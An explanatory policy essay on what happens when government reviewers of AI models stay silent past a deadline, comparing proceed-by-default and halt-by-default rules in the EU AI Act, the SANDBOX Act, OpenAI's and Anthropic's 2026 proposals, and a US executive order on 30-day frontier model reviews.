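# Default outcomes in AI governance when nobody objects in time

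## What is a default outcome in a review?

A default outcome is what a procedure produces if nobody entitled to act does so before the deadline. Every review with a time limit has one, even if its designers never considered it. Drug regulators, competition authorities and securities supervisors have dealt with this problem for decades. It is newer in artificial intelligence because governments have only recently begun to examine AI models before release.

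Suppose a developer submits a new model to a government body for a 30-day review. The reviewer gets access to the model and the developer's own test results. Its staff ask a few questions in the first two weeks, but the 30 days end without a decision. The default outcome determines whether the developer may then release the model.

American developers could face roughly this situation today. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models "for a period of up to 30 days" before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no rule for what happens after the 30 days. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) complained that nobody had defined when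 the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so if officials have since written a rule for silence, the public cannot read it.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Lawmakers often identify them by the computing power used to train them. De Mooy gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in some American texts and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. A natural reviewer would be the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It now appears on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence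 (CAISSI)*.

### The parts of the procedure

Answering the developer requires knowing four things. The first is the proposed action, which here is the release of the model. The second is who may object. Perhaps CAISI can, but a rival firm or a worried academic probably cannot, however good their evidence. The third is the review clock, which covers how long the reviewer has to decide and the rules on what starts, pauses, restarts and ends that period. The fourth is the rule for silence, which determines what happens if nobody objects in time.

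A default rule can take two basic forms. Under proceed-by-default, the proposed action may go ahead if no objection arrives in time, so after a 30-day review period the developer can release the model on day 31. Under halt-by-default, the action may not go ahead until someone expressly approves it, so the developer must wait for as long as approval takes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both defaults, each with a 30-day deadline. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application under the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* rules. Ordinarily the trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". A trial that would enrol people without their informed consent needs written authorization. The FDA must still answer within 30 days, but if it is late, the trial has to wait. A trial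 can also move from the first default to the second. Once the FDA has ordered a hold and the company has responded to every point in it, the agency again has 30 days to reply, but the trial stays on hold if the agency misses that deadline.

Some procedures have no rule for silence. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio (2020), in *Silence of the EU Authorities*, found that when EU institutions miss their deadlines, their silence has no legal meaning of its own. Unless legislation treats it as approval or refusal, the applicant can only sue the institution for failing to act. What the applicant may do in the meantime depends on the surrounding law. A company that needs a permit to sell a pesticide cannot sell it while the permit is pending, so the missing rule works as halt-by-default. A developer who needs no permit to publish a model can publish it without waiting for an answer. Trump's order expressly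 creates no licensing requirement, so on paper its lack of a rule for silence works as proceed-by-default.

When legislation treats silence as approval, lawyers call this silent, tacit or deemed approval. Under the opposite rule, deemed refusal, silence counts as a refusal. The applicant is no closer to approval than if they were still waiting, but they now have a decision to appeal. For example, if an EU institution refuses a citizen's request for a document and does not answer a second request within the time limit, the law treats its silence as a refusal, which the citizen can challenge in court. Most legal systems have both rules, according to ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts.

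### Proceeding can mean stopping

"Proceed" is the lenient default and "halt" the strict one only when the proposed action is a release. When the FDA proposes to terminate a drug trial, it notifies the company and invites a reply within 30 days. If the company does not reply, the trial ends. This is also proceed-by-default, but the proposed action is a shutdown and the silent party is the one under review. An AI regulator could send our developer the same kind of notice about a model already on the market.

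The proposed action may also be a safety rule. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote strict standards for mortgage lending into the Dodd-Frank Act, including a duty to check that borrowers could repay. It gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eighteen months from its opening to issue its own rules. If the bureau had issued none, many of the strict standards would have taken effect automatically. American lawyers call such provisions "hammers", the term Lipton (2026) uses in *Statutory Hammers*. The bureau issued its ability-to-repay rule in January 2013. Lipton argues that the threat still worked, since lenders brought data to the bureau and nobody sued afterwards. The argument rests mainly on comparing two provisions of one statute, and mortgage lenders may have had other reasons to cooperate at the time.

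A ban could work the same way. Suppose a legislature banned training models above a certain size after a given date unless the regulator had first issued safety standards. If the regulator did nothing, the ban would take effect, so AI companies would want the regulator to act quickly.

### Five reasons for the same silence

From where the developer sits, day 31 looks identical in at least five situations:

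- The reviewer tested the model, was content with it and saw no need to write.
- The reviewer has not finished.
- The reviewer is deadlocked. Two agencies must agree, say, and only one of them wants the model stopped.
- The reviewer never received a complete file, and believes that the 30 days have yet to begin.
- The reviewer has no members or no staff, and nobody has opened the file.

Under silent approval, all of these situations count as if the reviewer were satisfied. How much silence should lower an estimate of the risk depends on how common each situation is. Officials may also deliberately delay acting on a file, which can be a form of what political scientists call a non-decision.

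The 43-day US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 was a real case of the empty office. Companies that want to sell securities to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC still accepted these statements during the shutdown, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) warned its clients that it would not review them. Companies filed more than 900, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025), and the staff also had unfinished reviews of older filings. A company that heard nothing from the SEC could therefore have been waiting on an unfinished review or on one that had never started.

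Whether new filings took effect without SEC action depended on a standard clause called a "delaying amendment". A registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but companies commonly add this clause to prevent that until the SEC acts. Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* (2025) explains that filings without the clause would still take effect after 20 days. The applicant could therefore choose between proceed-by-default and halt-by-default, and a company willing to do without the SEC's review could go to market without anyone at the agency having read its filing.

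Incomplete files cause another problem, because the two sides may disagree about when the clock started. When an EU country notifies the European Commission of a subsidy it wants to pay, the Commission's two months run only from the receipt of a complete notification, as Athanasiadou and Eliantonio describe. An official who keeps finding gaps in the file can therefore keep the clock from starting. The FDA's 30 days start when it receives a file, even an incomplete one. The agency can order a clinical hold if the file lacks the information needed to judge the risks, but someone there has to notice the gap and order the hold in time. If our developer's file were incomplete, a deadline like the FDA's would have passed by day 31, while the clock under a rule like the Commission's might not have started.

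The default also breaks deadlocks. If CAISI and an intelligence agency both had to clear the model and could not agree, the agency that favoured release would get its way under proceed-by-default, and the other would under halt-by-default. That agency would not have to persuade anyone, only to keep disagreeing until the deadline.

A reviewer who is late can say so. The European Commission's code of conduct requires staff who cannot meet a time limit to send a holding reply with a date by which to expect the full one. Unlike our developer, the applicant then knows that somebody has the file and has not finished with it.

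### The two errors

A reviewer can make a mistake by releasing something dangerous or by holding back something safe. The default outcome matters when files arrive faster than people can read them, because some files then don't get a decision in time.

Suppose a reviewer receives twenty models in a month and can properly examine only twelve. The other eight are still unexamined on day 31, when the default applies to them. One of the eight is dangerous, but nobody knows it. Under proceed-by-default, all eight are released on time, including the dangerous one. Under halt-by-default, none is released, so the seven harmless models are delayed along with the dangerous one. The reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases. Whoever wrote the default, perhaps years earlier, chose whether an overloaded office would release dangerous models or delay harmless ones.

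The seven-to-one count does not settle which rule is better, because wrongly delaying a release and wrongly allowing one do different amounts of harm. Delay is a serious burden in a fast-moving industry. An earlier draft of Trump's order would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the cut to 30, arguing that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. But a dangerous release may be impossible to undo. The FDA can order a hold on a trial that is already running, so it can still act after day 30. A regulator cannot do the same for a model once the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

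EU law follows roughly this line. If the European Commission has not ruled on a merger within 25 working days, or within 90 once it has opened a full investigation, the merger counts as approved. Medicines, genetically modified crops and pesticides are not approved by default. Athanasiadou and Eliantonio think the reason is obvious, since a missed deadline should not authorize an unsafe substance. They add that legislators could have made silence a refusal in these fields, but did not. The choice of default also depends on more than risk to health. When EU employees make a request of their employer and hear nothing for four months, the request counts as refused. The one exception is when they give notice that they intend to publish something about the Union's work, in which case 30 working days of silence count as no objection. Free expression is a fundamental right, and the drafters evidently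 thought it worse to delay a publication wrongly than to allow one wrongly.

When proceeding is the default, the protection a review provides also depends on how easily a reviewer can object. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA described its trial procedure as one that "gives reviewers little time to decide". Its officials can therefore order a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. One commenter had wanted holds to wait until the company had used up every appeal, except where the safety or rights of the people in the trial were at stake. Even a hold ordered by telephone needs a ground, such as an unreasonable risk or a deficient file. A shortage of reviewers is not a listed ground, so an FDA official who has a complete file but no time to study it has no listed ground for stopping the trial.

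### Single cases and general rules

The developer's day 31 concerns a single case. The Dodd-Frank hammer was a default on a rule, and would have bound mortgage lenders across the United States if regulators had not acted in time. Reviewers of single cases mostly fall behind because of workload, and can catch up, but rules tend to stall because people disagree about them, and can stay stalled for a very long time. The Dodd-Frank Act also required regulators to issue rules on executive pay within nine months of July 2010, but included no hammer for those rules. Lipton reports that regulators had still not finalized any as of March 2026, so the default of no rule remained in place about fifteen years after the deadline.

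A default also affects how people who do act in time bargain over a rule. Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep debit card fees "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of the payments, but put no figure in the statute. If a court struck down the Fed's cap, fees would become practically unregulated again, so banks had nothing to lose by suing. The Fed first proposed a cap of 12 cents per payment, then settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the amount paid. Lipton suspects that the Fed raised the cap because it feared the banks would sue, though this is a guess about its motive. Merchants ended up suing instead, because they wanted a lower cap.

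One sort of default can be nested inside the other. Congress might pass a law that bars releasing a frontier model without express approval, and include a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. If that date passed without a vote while our developer was still waiting for an answer, halt-by-default would end with the law. The developer could then release the model, although neither the reviewer nor Congress had decided to allow it.

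## What do AI laws and proposals say happens when the reviewer is silent?

AI legislation contains both defaults, sometimes in the same statute. The most detailed rules already in force are in the EU's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The Act does not require the developer of a frontier model to get approval before release, so our developer's day 31 has no European equivalent. Its rules on silence cover tests of high-risk systems and decisions by one public body that others may contest.

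### Tests that start without an answer

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test a hiring tool on real applicants before selling it must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the law treats both the test and the plan as approved. The FDA's rule for drug trials works in much the same way.

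The exception applies wherever national law "does not provide for a tacit approval", even if the law does not forbid such approval. In those countries, the test still needs an authorisation. A company testing the same tool in two countries could therefore start on day 31 in one and wait indefinitely in the other.

The article also does not specify what starts the 30 days or what counts as an answer. If a request for a missing document counts, an official can prevent silent approval just by sending one. If it does not, the authority may have to reject an incomplete plan to stop the test from going ahead.

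Even if nobody has read a test's plan, the test can last only six months, though the company can extend it by up to six more if it gives notice first. The company must also register most tests in an EU database, and any ethical review that other laws require still applies. These limits help explain why the EU treats silence as approval for these tests but not for medicines or pesticides. The company gets only a temporary trial and still cannot put the product on the market.

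In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act. It left the sentence on a reviewer's silence unchanged but extended its scope to tests of AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Separate laws on testing those products still apply.

The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and industrial machinery, but the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan. The article borrows many of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the one that treats silence as approval, so a test cannot start if the authority never replies. The drafters may have wanted to avoid disturbing the approval systems that vehicles and aircraft already have. They may also have worried about bystanders who never volunteered for a test, although that concern would apply to a faulty lift as well as a self-driving car.

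### Silence that confirms a decision

In four other articles a public body has already made a decision, and silence from the bodies that could object lets it stand.

The EU AI Act normally requires a company to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Under Article 46, a national authority can let the company sell the system before the assessment is finished for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, and the exemption counts as justified if none of them objects within 15 calendar days. The authority may withhold sensitive operational data about law enforcement, so other governments may let the 15 days pass knowing very little about the system. The main high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so no authority should have needed this power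 yet.

Under the EU AI Act, silence can also keep a product off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a non-compliant system first orders the company to correct it. If the company does not, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system, and must notify the Commission and the other EU countries. Under *Article 79.8*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, the restriction or ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. Authorities in the other countries must then restrict the system too, so one country's regulator can take a product off the whole EU market without any other regulator having examined it. If the Commission or another authority objects in time, the dispute goes to the EU-level procedure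 in the EU AI Act's *Article 81*.

Other governments therefore get about six times as long to contest an ordinary ban as to contest an exemption. The shorter period is defensible if exemptions are for emergencies, when three months of legal doubt would defeat the purpose. But it also gives governments less time to review a decision that lets an unassessed system into use.

"Notified bodies" assess high-risk AI systems for their makers. Under *Article 30* of the EU AI Act, an organisation nominated by a member state may start this work only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects in time, so silence lets it proceed. Objectors have two weeks if the organisation has an accreditation certificate, and two months if the nominating country relies on other documents, which leave more to check.

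The last of the four is about general rules. The Commission can use "delegated acts" to change parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Under the version of Article 97 that the European Union adopted in 2026, a delegated act takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend the period by another three months. The Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection.

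The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Delegated acts can add uses to the high-risk list or remove them, so the law can become stricter or looser if neither institution objects under Article 97.

### The SANDBOX Act's 134 days

The clearest American example of silent approval in AI is a bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask for a temporary waiver of federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. The full text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, and the procedure runs as follows:

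1. The applicant sends a completed application to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The director has 14 days to forward it to every agency whose rules are at issue.
2. Each agency has 90 days from receipt to approve or deny the waiver and send the director a record of its decision.
3. An agency may request one extension of 30 days.
4. If no record arrives in time, the director "shall presume" that the agency does not object and "may proceed with the application".

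With the extension, an agency that stays silent is presumed to have no objection after at most 134 days, if the director forwards the file on time. *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (The American Prospect, 2025) pointed out that the bill does not require the director to grant the extension. The director may also file applications, so the same official could request a waiver, refuse an agency more time to study it, and presume that the agency had no objection.

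The director "may" proceed, and so presumably may decline to. No waiver takes effect until the applicant has signed a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency, so this is not quite automatic approval. Read literally, the bill still requires the signature of an agency head who ignored the application for four months. It has no rule for an agency head who refuses to sign, and a refusal could become a second chance to object or lead to a lawsuit.

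The presumption covers only the first deadline. If an agency would approve the waiver with better safeguards, the applicant has 60 days to revise the application and can then resubmit it for a second review of up to 60 days. There is no stated default if the agency misses this second deadline, or if the director misses the 60-day deadline for deciding an appeal.

### Reasons for refusing, none for silence

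An agency that denies a waiver must describe the risks, explain how the waiver could cause them and estimate how likely they are. It must also explain why it could not approve part of the application or fix the problem with changes, and include the information it relied on. Even an approval needs a record that lists any foreseeable risks and, where applicable, how the applicant will reduce them. Not responding requires no writing, so it is by far the least work for an official with many applications and little time.

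The written agreement must contain terms to reduce the risks "described in the record of the agency decision", and the company's public notice must warn consumers about risks identified there. If the agency stays silent, there is no record, so there are no recorded risks for the agreement or the notice to address. The director can revoke a waiver only if the company breaks the agreement, so a company whose application nobody examined might have the fewest conditions to break. It would still have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and consumers could still sue it for damages.

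Could anyone challenge the silent grant in court? The bill lists four things that count as final agency action, the usual condition for judicial review:

- a record of an agency's decision
- the renewal of a waiver
- the director's failure to provide the written agreement
- the revocation of a waiver

The list of decisions open to judicial review does not include a waiver granted because an agency stayed silent. The list does not claim to be complete, so a consumer group could argue that the signed agreement is a final action under ordinary administrative law. The lack of reasons might help the group, since American courts often strike down decisions that an agency has not explained. The government would reply that Congress did not require an explanation. The applicant is in a much safer position. If an agency denies the waiver, the applicant can appeal to the director, who can overrule the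 agency, and the denial is expressly open to judicial review.

### The burden on regulators

Cruz argues for the bill by saying that outdated or inflexible rules hold AI developers back and that the United States could lose the AI race to China. His committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the waivers as a way to experiment while preserving accountability, with regular reports to Congress. It also cites as precedents the regulatory sandbox Britain set up for financial technology in 2016 and the one Utah opened to all industries in 2021.

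None of this defends the presumption in particular. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that supports the bill, came closer when it praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. The problem is real, since agencies wrote the rules that applicants want suspended and have little reason to hurry. Without some consequence for delay, they could defeat the whole program by leaving applications unanswered.

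Opponents describe the bill in nearly the same terms. Anna Aurilio of the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, told The American Prospect that the bill makes opponents of deregulation act to stop it, whereas normally the status quo is the default. The magazine's main practical objection is that companies could file thousands of applications, and some would go through because nobody had reached them. The bill doesn't limit how many applications a company may file or how many rules each may include. The magazine adds that staff cuts have left agencies less able to cope.

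This makes the overload worse than in the earlier example of twenty models and twelve reviews, because here the applicants can create it. An agency also can't reject many applications at once with a form letter, since each denial needs its own reasons. As safeguards, the bill requires each application to set out the product's risks and benefits, and it lets the director decline to proceed. But the director's office would be running a program whose stated purpose is to encourage AI development, so it seems unlikely to provide a strict second review.

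Under the bill, when an agency grants a waiver that the director requested, any other company may apply to use it. The text leaves unclear whether a presumed lack of objection counts as a grant. If it does, one missed deadline could open a waiver to an entire industry. Congress had not enacted the bill when AGORA copied its text in February 2026, so these effects are predictions.

### OpenAI's deadline

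OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) applies a similar default to the release of frontier models. It asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. Congress would set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy "without penalty".

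CAISI could not stop a release, so its silence matters less than an FDA reviewer's would. A developer that received an alarming report could still release the model, but it would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If the report never arrived, there would be no findings to publish. The deadline therefore mostly affects whether the public learns the government's view of a model before people start using it.

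OpenAI gives several reasons for denying CAISI a veto. It argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". It wants developers to remain free to share models with outside testers before or during the government's review. It worries that slow reviews would discourage "iterative deployment", or releasing successive versions. It also warns against giving a new institution more duties than it can perform.

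The last of these is a good reason to build CAISI up before making its evaluations compulsory, as OpenAI proposes. The point about expertise is weaker than it looks, because having many testers does not settle who should decide. A dozen outside laboratories could test a model and send their results to one agency with the power to stop it. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with leaving each release to the company, though a Congress that adopted the plan would at least have chosen that arrangement.

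*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique with the same title as the plan, goes through the plan clause by clause. Khan objects that the deadline rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because the busier CAISI gets, the more models are released without an evaluation. Khan thinks disclosure and liability may be enough for ordinary harms, but that a lawsuit does not undo a biological attack. Khan would either fund CAISI in proportion to its workload or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

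Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so reviewers are unlikely to face the flood of applications that critics fear from the SANDBOX Act. But each laboratory releases more than one model, and rivals could submit theirs in the same week. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects it would be short of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay far more, and of secure computing facilities for classified work. A few unfilled posts could contribute more to an overload than the number of applicants.

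Khan also grants OpenAI's strongest point, that the plan avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its release. That concern is serious if an administration might use safety reviews to punish a company it dislikes. But the plan also means that nobody in the system can order a company to stop before release.

Two details need fixing even if one accepts OpenAI's general approach. First, the phrase "other constraints" includes no exception for delays the developer causes, such as giving CAISI access to the model a week late. Second, elsewhere in the blueprint OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban from government devices any model that lacks a recognized safety evaluation. If CAISI ran out of time and no other recognized evaluator had tested the model, the developer would face a kind of penalty, because it could sell the model to everyone except the government.

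### Anthropic's two silences

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, also from June 2026, sets out a range of ways to block or deter dangerous models, which Anthropic invited legislators to combine. Khan compares the approach to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft because the government could block or reverse a deployment. But a developer would not have to wait for an official to clear each model, and release would go ahead unless someone with authority acted against it.

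Developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could step in if it found one of four violations:

- The required reports or evaluations are missing.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

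The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The ban would resemble the FDA's clinical hold.

One of Anthropic's optional safeguards would require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy first, but it would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Suppose the agency halted our developer's model and the period was 60 days. The developer could release the model again on day 61 if the judge had not ruled. The original release also stands if the agency does nothing, so the developer benefits when either body is silent. The argument for this safeguard is that an agency should not be able to shut a company down indefinitely without a court's approval. But if the court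 had a backlog, the halt could end even though the model was dangerous. Anthropic also suggests fast-tracking such cases, which would reduce the problem if judges could keep up with the technical evidence.

Anthropic's framework is stricter than OpenAI's about unfinished evaluations. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer no longer has to wait if the evaluator runs out of time, whereas Anthropic's treats an evaluator having too little time as grounds for action against the developer. The evaluator is CAISI in OpenAI's plan and mainly independent organisations in Anthropic's, but Anthropic's framework gives the developer a much stronger incentive to make sure the evaluation gets finished.

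Another of Anthropic's optional safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Agency staff who spotted a danger that both the company and its evaluator had missed could act only if they also found a fault in the paperwork or the evaluation.

### Rules under which inaction means stopping

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would have the US Department of Energy run an evaluation program for the most powerful AI systems. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part in the program and handing over the information the department requests. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

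This is an incomplete halting rule, because the bill makes deployment depend on taking part in the program but does not expressly require the developer to pass. A developer that had submitted everything and heard nothing could argue that it had complied. The rule would block deployment most clearly if the department never opened the program, because no developer could then take part. The effect would be similar to the hypothetical ban on large training runs described earlier.

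The US government has already made stopping the default for some of its own uses of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by April 2026, unless an exception applied.

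Under OMB's order, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only by determining in writing that it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. If officials do nothing, the agency is supposed to stop using the system. The SANDBOX Act does the reverse, requiring an agency to give written reasons to keep a rule in force. The weakness of OMB's order is that the agency using the software is also responsible for switching it off. A private developer cannot launch a product without somebody noticing, but an office can miss an internal deadline and keep using the software.

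In China, companies may not go ahead just because the regulator hasn't answered. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the Chinese public that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The measures don't cover companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Registration follows earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which give the regulator 30 working days to register a complete file and have no provision treating a late answer as registration.

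Those earlier rules let a company register up to ten working days after launching a service. But in practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China has made companies wait for clearance before opening generative AI services to the general public, so it can keep a service from the public without rejecting it. Baidu, for instance, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and ran it for a limited group of users, but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the regulator had cleared it.

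### The rules side by side

| Text | Clock | Effect of silence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | 30 days | Test may start, if national law provides for tacit approval | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 60a | None stated | Test waits for an agreed plan | In force; countries may opt in |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | 15 calendar days | Exemption from prior assessment stands | In force |
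| EU AI Act, Article 79 | 3 months; 30 days for prohibited practices | National restriction stands and spreads to other EU countries | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 30 | 2 weeks with accreditation; 2 months without | Testing organisation may start work | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 97 | 3 months, extendable by 3 | Delegated act takes effect | In force |
| SANDBOX Act | 90 days, with a possible 30 more | Director presumes no objection and may proceed | Senate bill, not enacted as of February 2026 |
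| OpenAI's blueprint | Left to Congress | Developer may release the model | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Length of provisional remedies left open | Release stands if the agency is silent; provisional halt lapses if the court is | Company proposal with several options |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No deadline that clears a model | No deployment without taking part in the program | Senate bill, introduced September 2025 |
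| OMB order on high-impact AI | One year, to April 2026 | Agency must stop using a non-compliant system | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers |
| China's generative AI measures | 30 working days for a complete file | Public service stays unregistered and, in practice, waits | In force since August 2023 |

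## How did the voluntary 30-day review of frontier models work in the United States in 2026?

Under President Trump's order of June 2026, a developer can release a frontier model without waiting for the government's answer. OpenAI still waited for an answer before it released its GPT-5.6 models to the public that summer. The most likely reason is what had just happened to its competitor Anthropic.

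### What the order allows

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described a May draft under which the government would ask labs to give officials access to their models at least 90 days before public release. The final text in the Federal Register gives the government access for up to 30 days. The cut was bigger than it looks because the draft set a minimum and the final order set a maximum.

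The two periods also end at different events. The draft counted back from public release, but the order counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", organizations that get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long these partners may have the model before the public does, so a partners-only stage could last for weeks after the 30 days without anyone exceeding the limit.

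On paper, the developer does not have to wait, because the order gives officials no decision to make about release and section 3(c) disclaims any licensing requirement. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets section 3(c) as ruling out "an FDA for AI", but also notes that the order's classified benchmark for dangerous capabilities is something a mandatory system would need.

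Two clauses near the end of the order weaken the developer's position. Section 5(a) preserves every power agencies already have by law, so section 3(c) does not protect a developer from an agency acting under another statute. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept a model for 45 days.

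### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to tell Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fable 5 was the version open to the public, so the shutdown withdrew a product already in use.

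The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the letter most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

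Export licensing is halt-by-default, because the exporter has to wait until Commerce grants a licence. If Just Security has identified the right statute, a single private letter changed the default for a model that was already on the market. Before June 12, Anthropic could offer the model to foreigners without asking anyone, and afterwards it needed explicit approval.

Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. The company said these flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Some observers suspected the government of holding a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Outsiders cannot determine the government's motive without seeing the letter.

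The Commerce Department relented in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations, Stratfor reported, citing the company's statement. Both models returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI had been previewing its GPT-5.6 models to the government for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch at first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

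OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI more delicately described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the change with "Bad news".

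According to OpenAI, officials supported a broad launch very soon, barring any concerns in the additional testing period. That sounds like approval by default, but the company announced a public launch date on the night of July 7, the same day a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given its approval. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported the news on July 8, and the models went on general release on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries and that OpenAI had made many changes along the way.

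The process took roughly six weeks from the first previews to the public launch. This is the best public evidence of how long an American review lasts, but it is weak because the framework that the order called for did not exist yet, and the month of previews and meetings may not have been a full month of testing. The timing does match the order's two stages, with about a month for the government and then 13 days for the partners. If the 30 days began with the first previews, they ended at about the time the partners got access, before the public launch.

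### Why a developer waits for a yes

Suppose our developer reaches day 31 without an answer. Waiting two more weeks for a yes would cost it $40 million in lost sales. If it released the model now and the government forced it to withdraw, it would lose $500 million in refunds, cancelled contracts and damaged reputation. Assuming a yes would remove the risk of withdrawal, releasing now makes sense only if that risk is below 8% (40/500). After June 12, a cautious executive could easily have estimated the risk as higher.

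The figures are invented, but the comparison shows how a rule that lets developers proceed can stop them in practice. The government can deter a release without forbidding it, as long as it can punish the company afterwards and has punished one recently enough that others remember. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument and calls the export controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every future frontier model.

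The power to intervene later cannot fully explain why developers wait for an express yes, though, because the FDA has a similar power over drug trials and companies still start them on day 31. The FDA publishes its grounds for a hold, so a company with a complete file and a sound safety plan can judge its chances. A developer that has only heard about a secret letter to a competitor cannot do this, because it does not know whether the government objected to a fixable flaw or to the competitor itself. An express yes offers some protection in either case, so it is worth waiting for.

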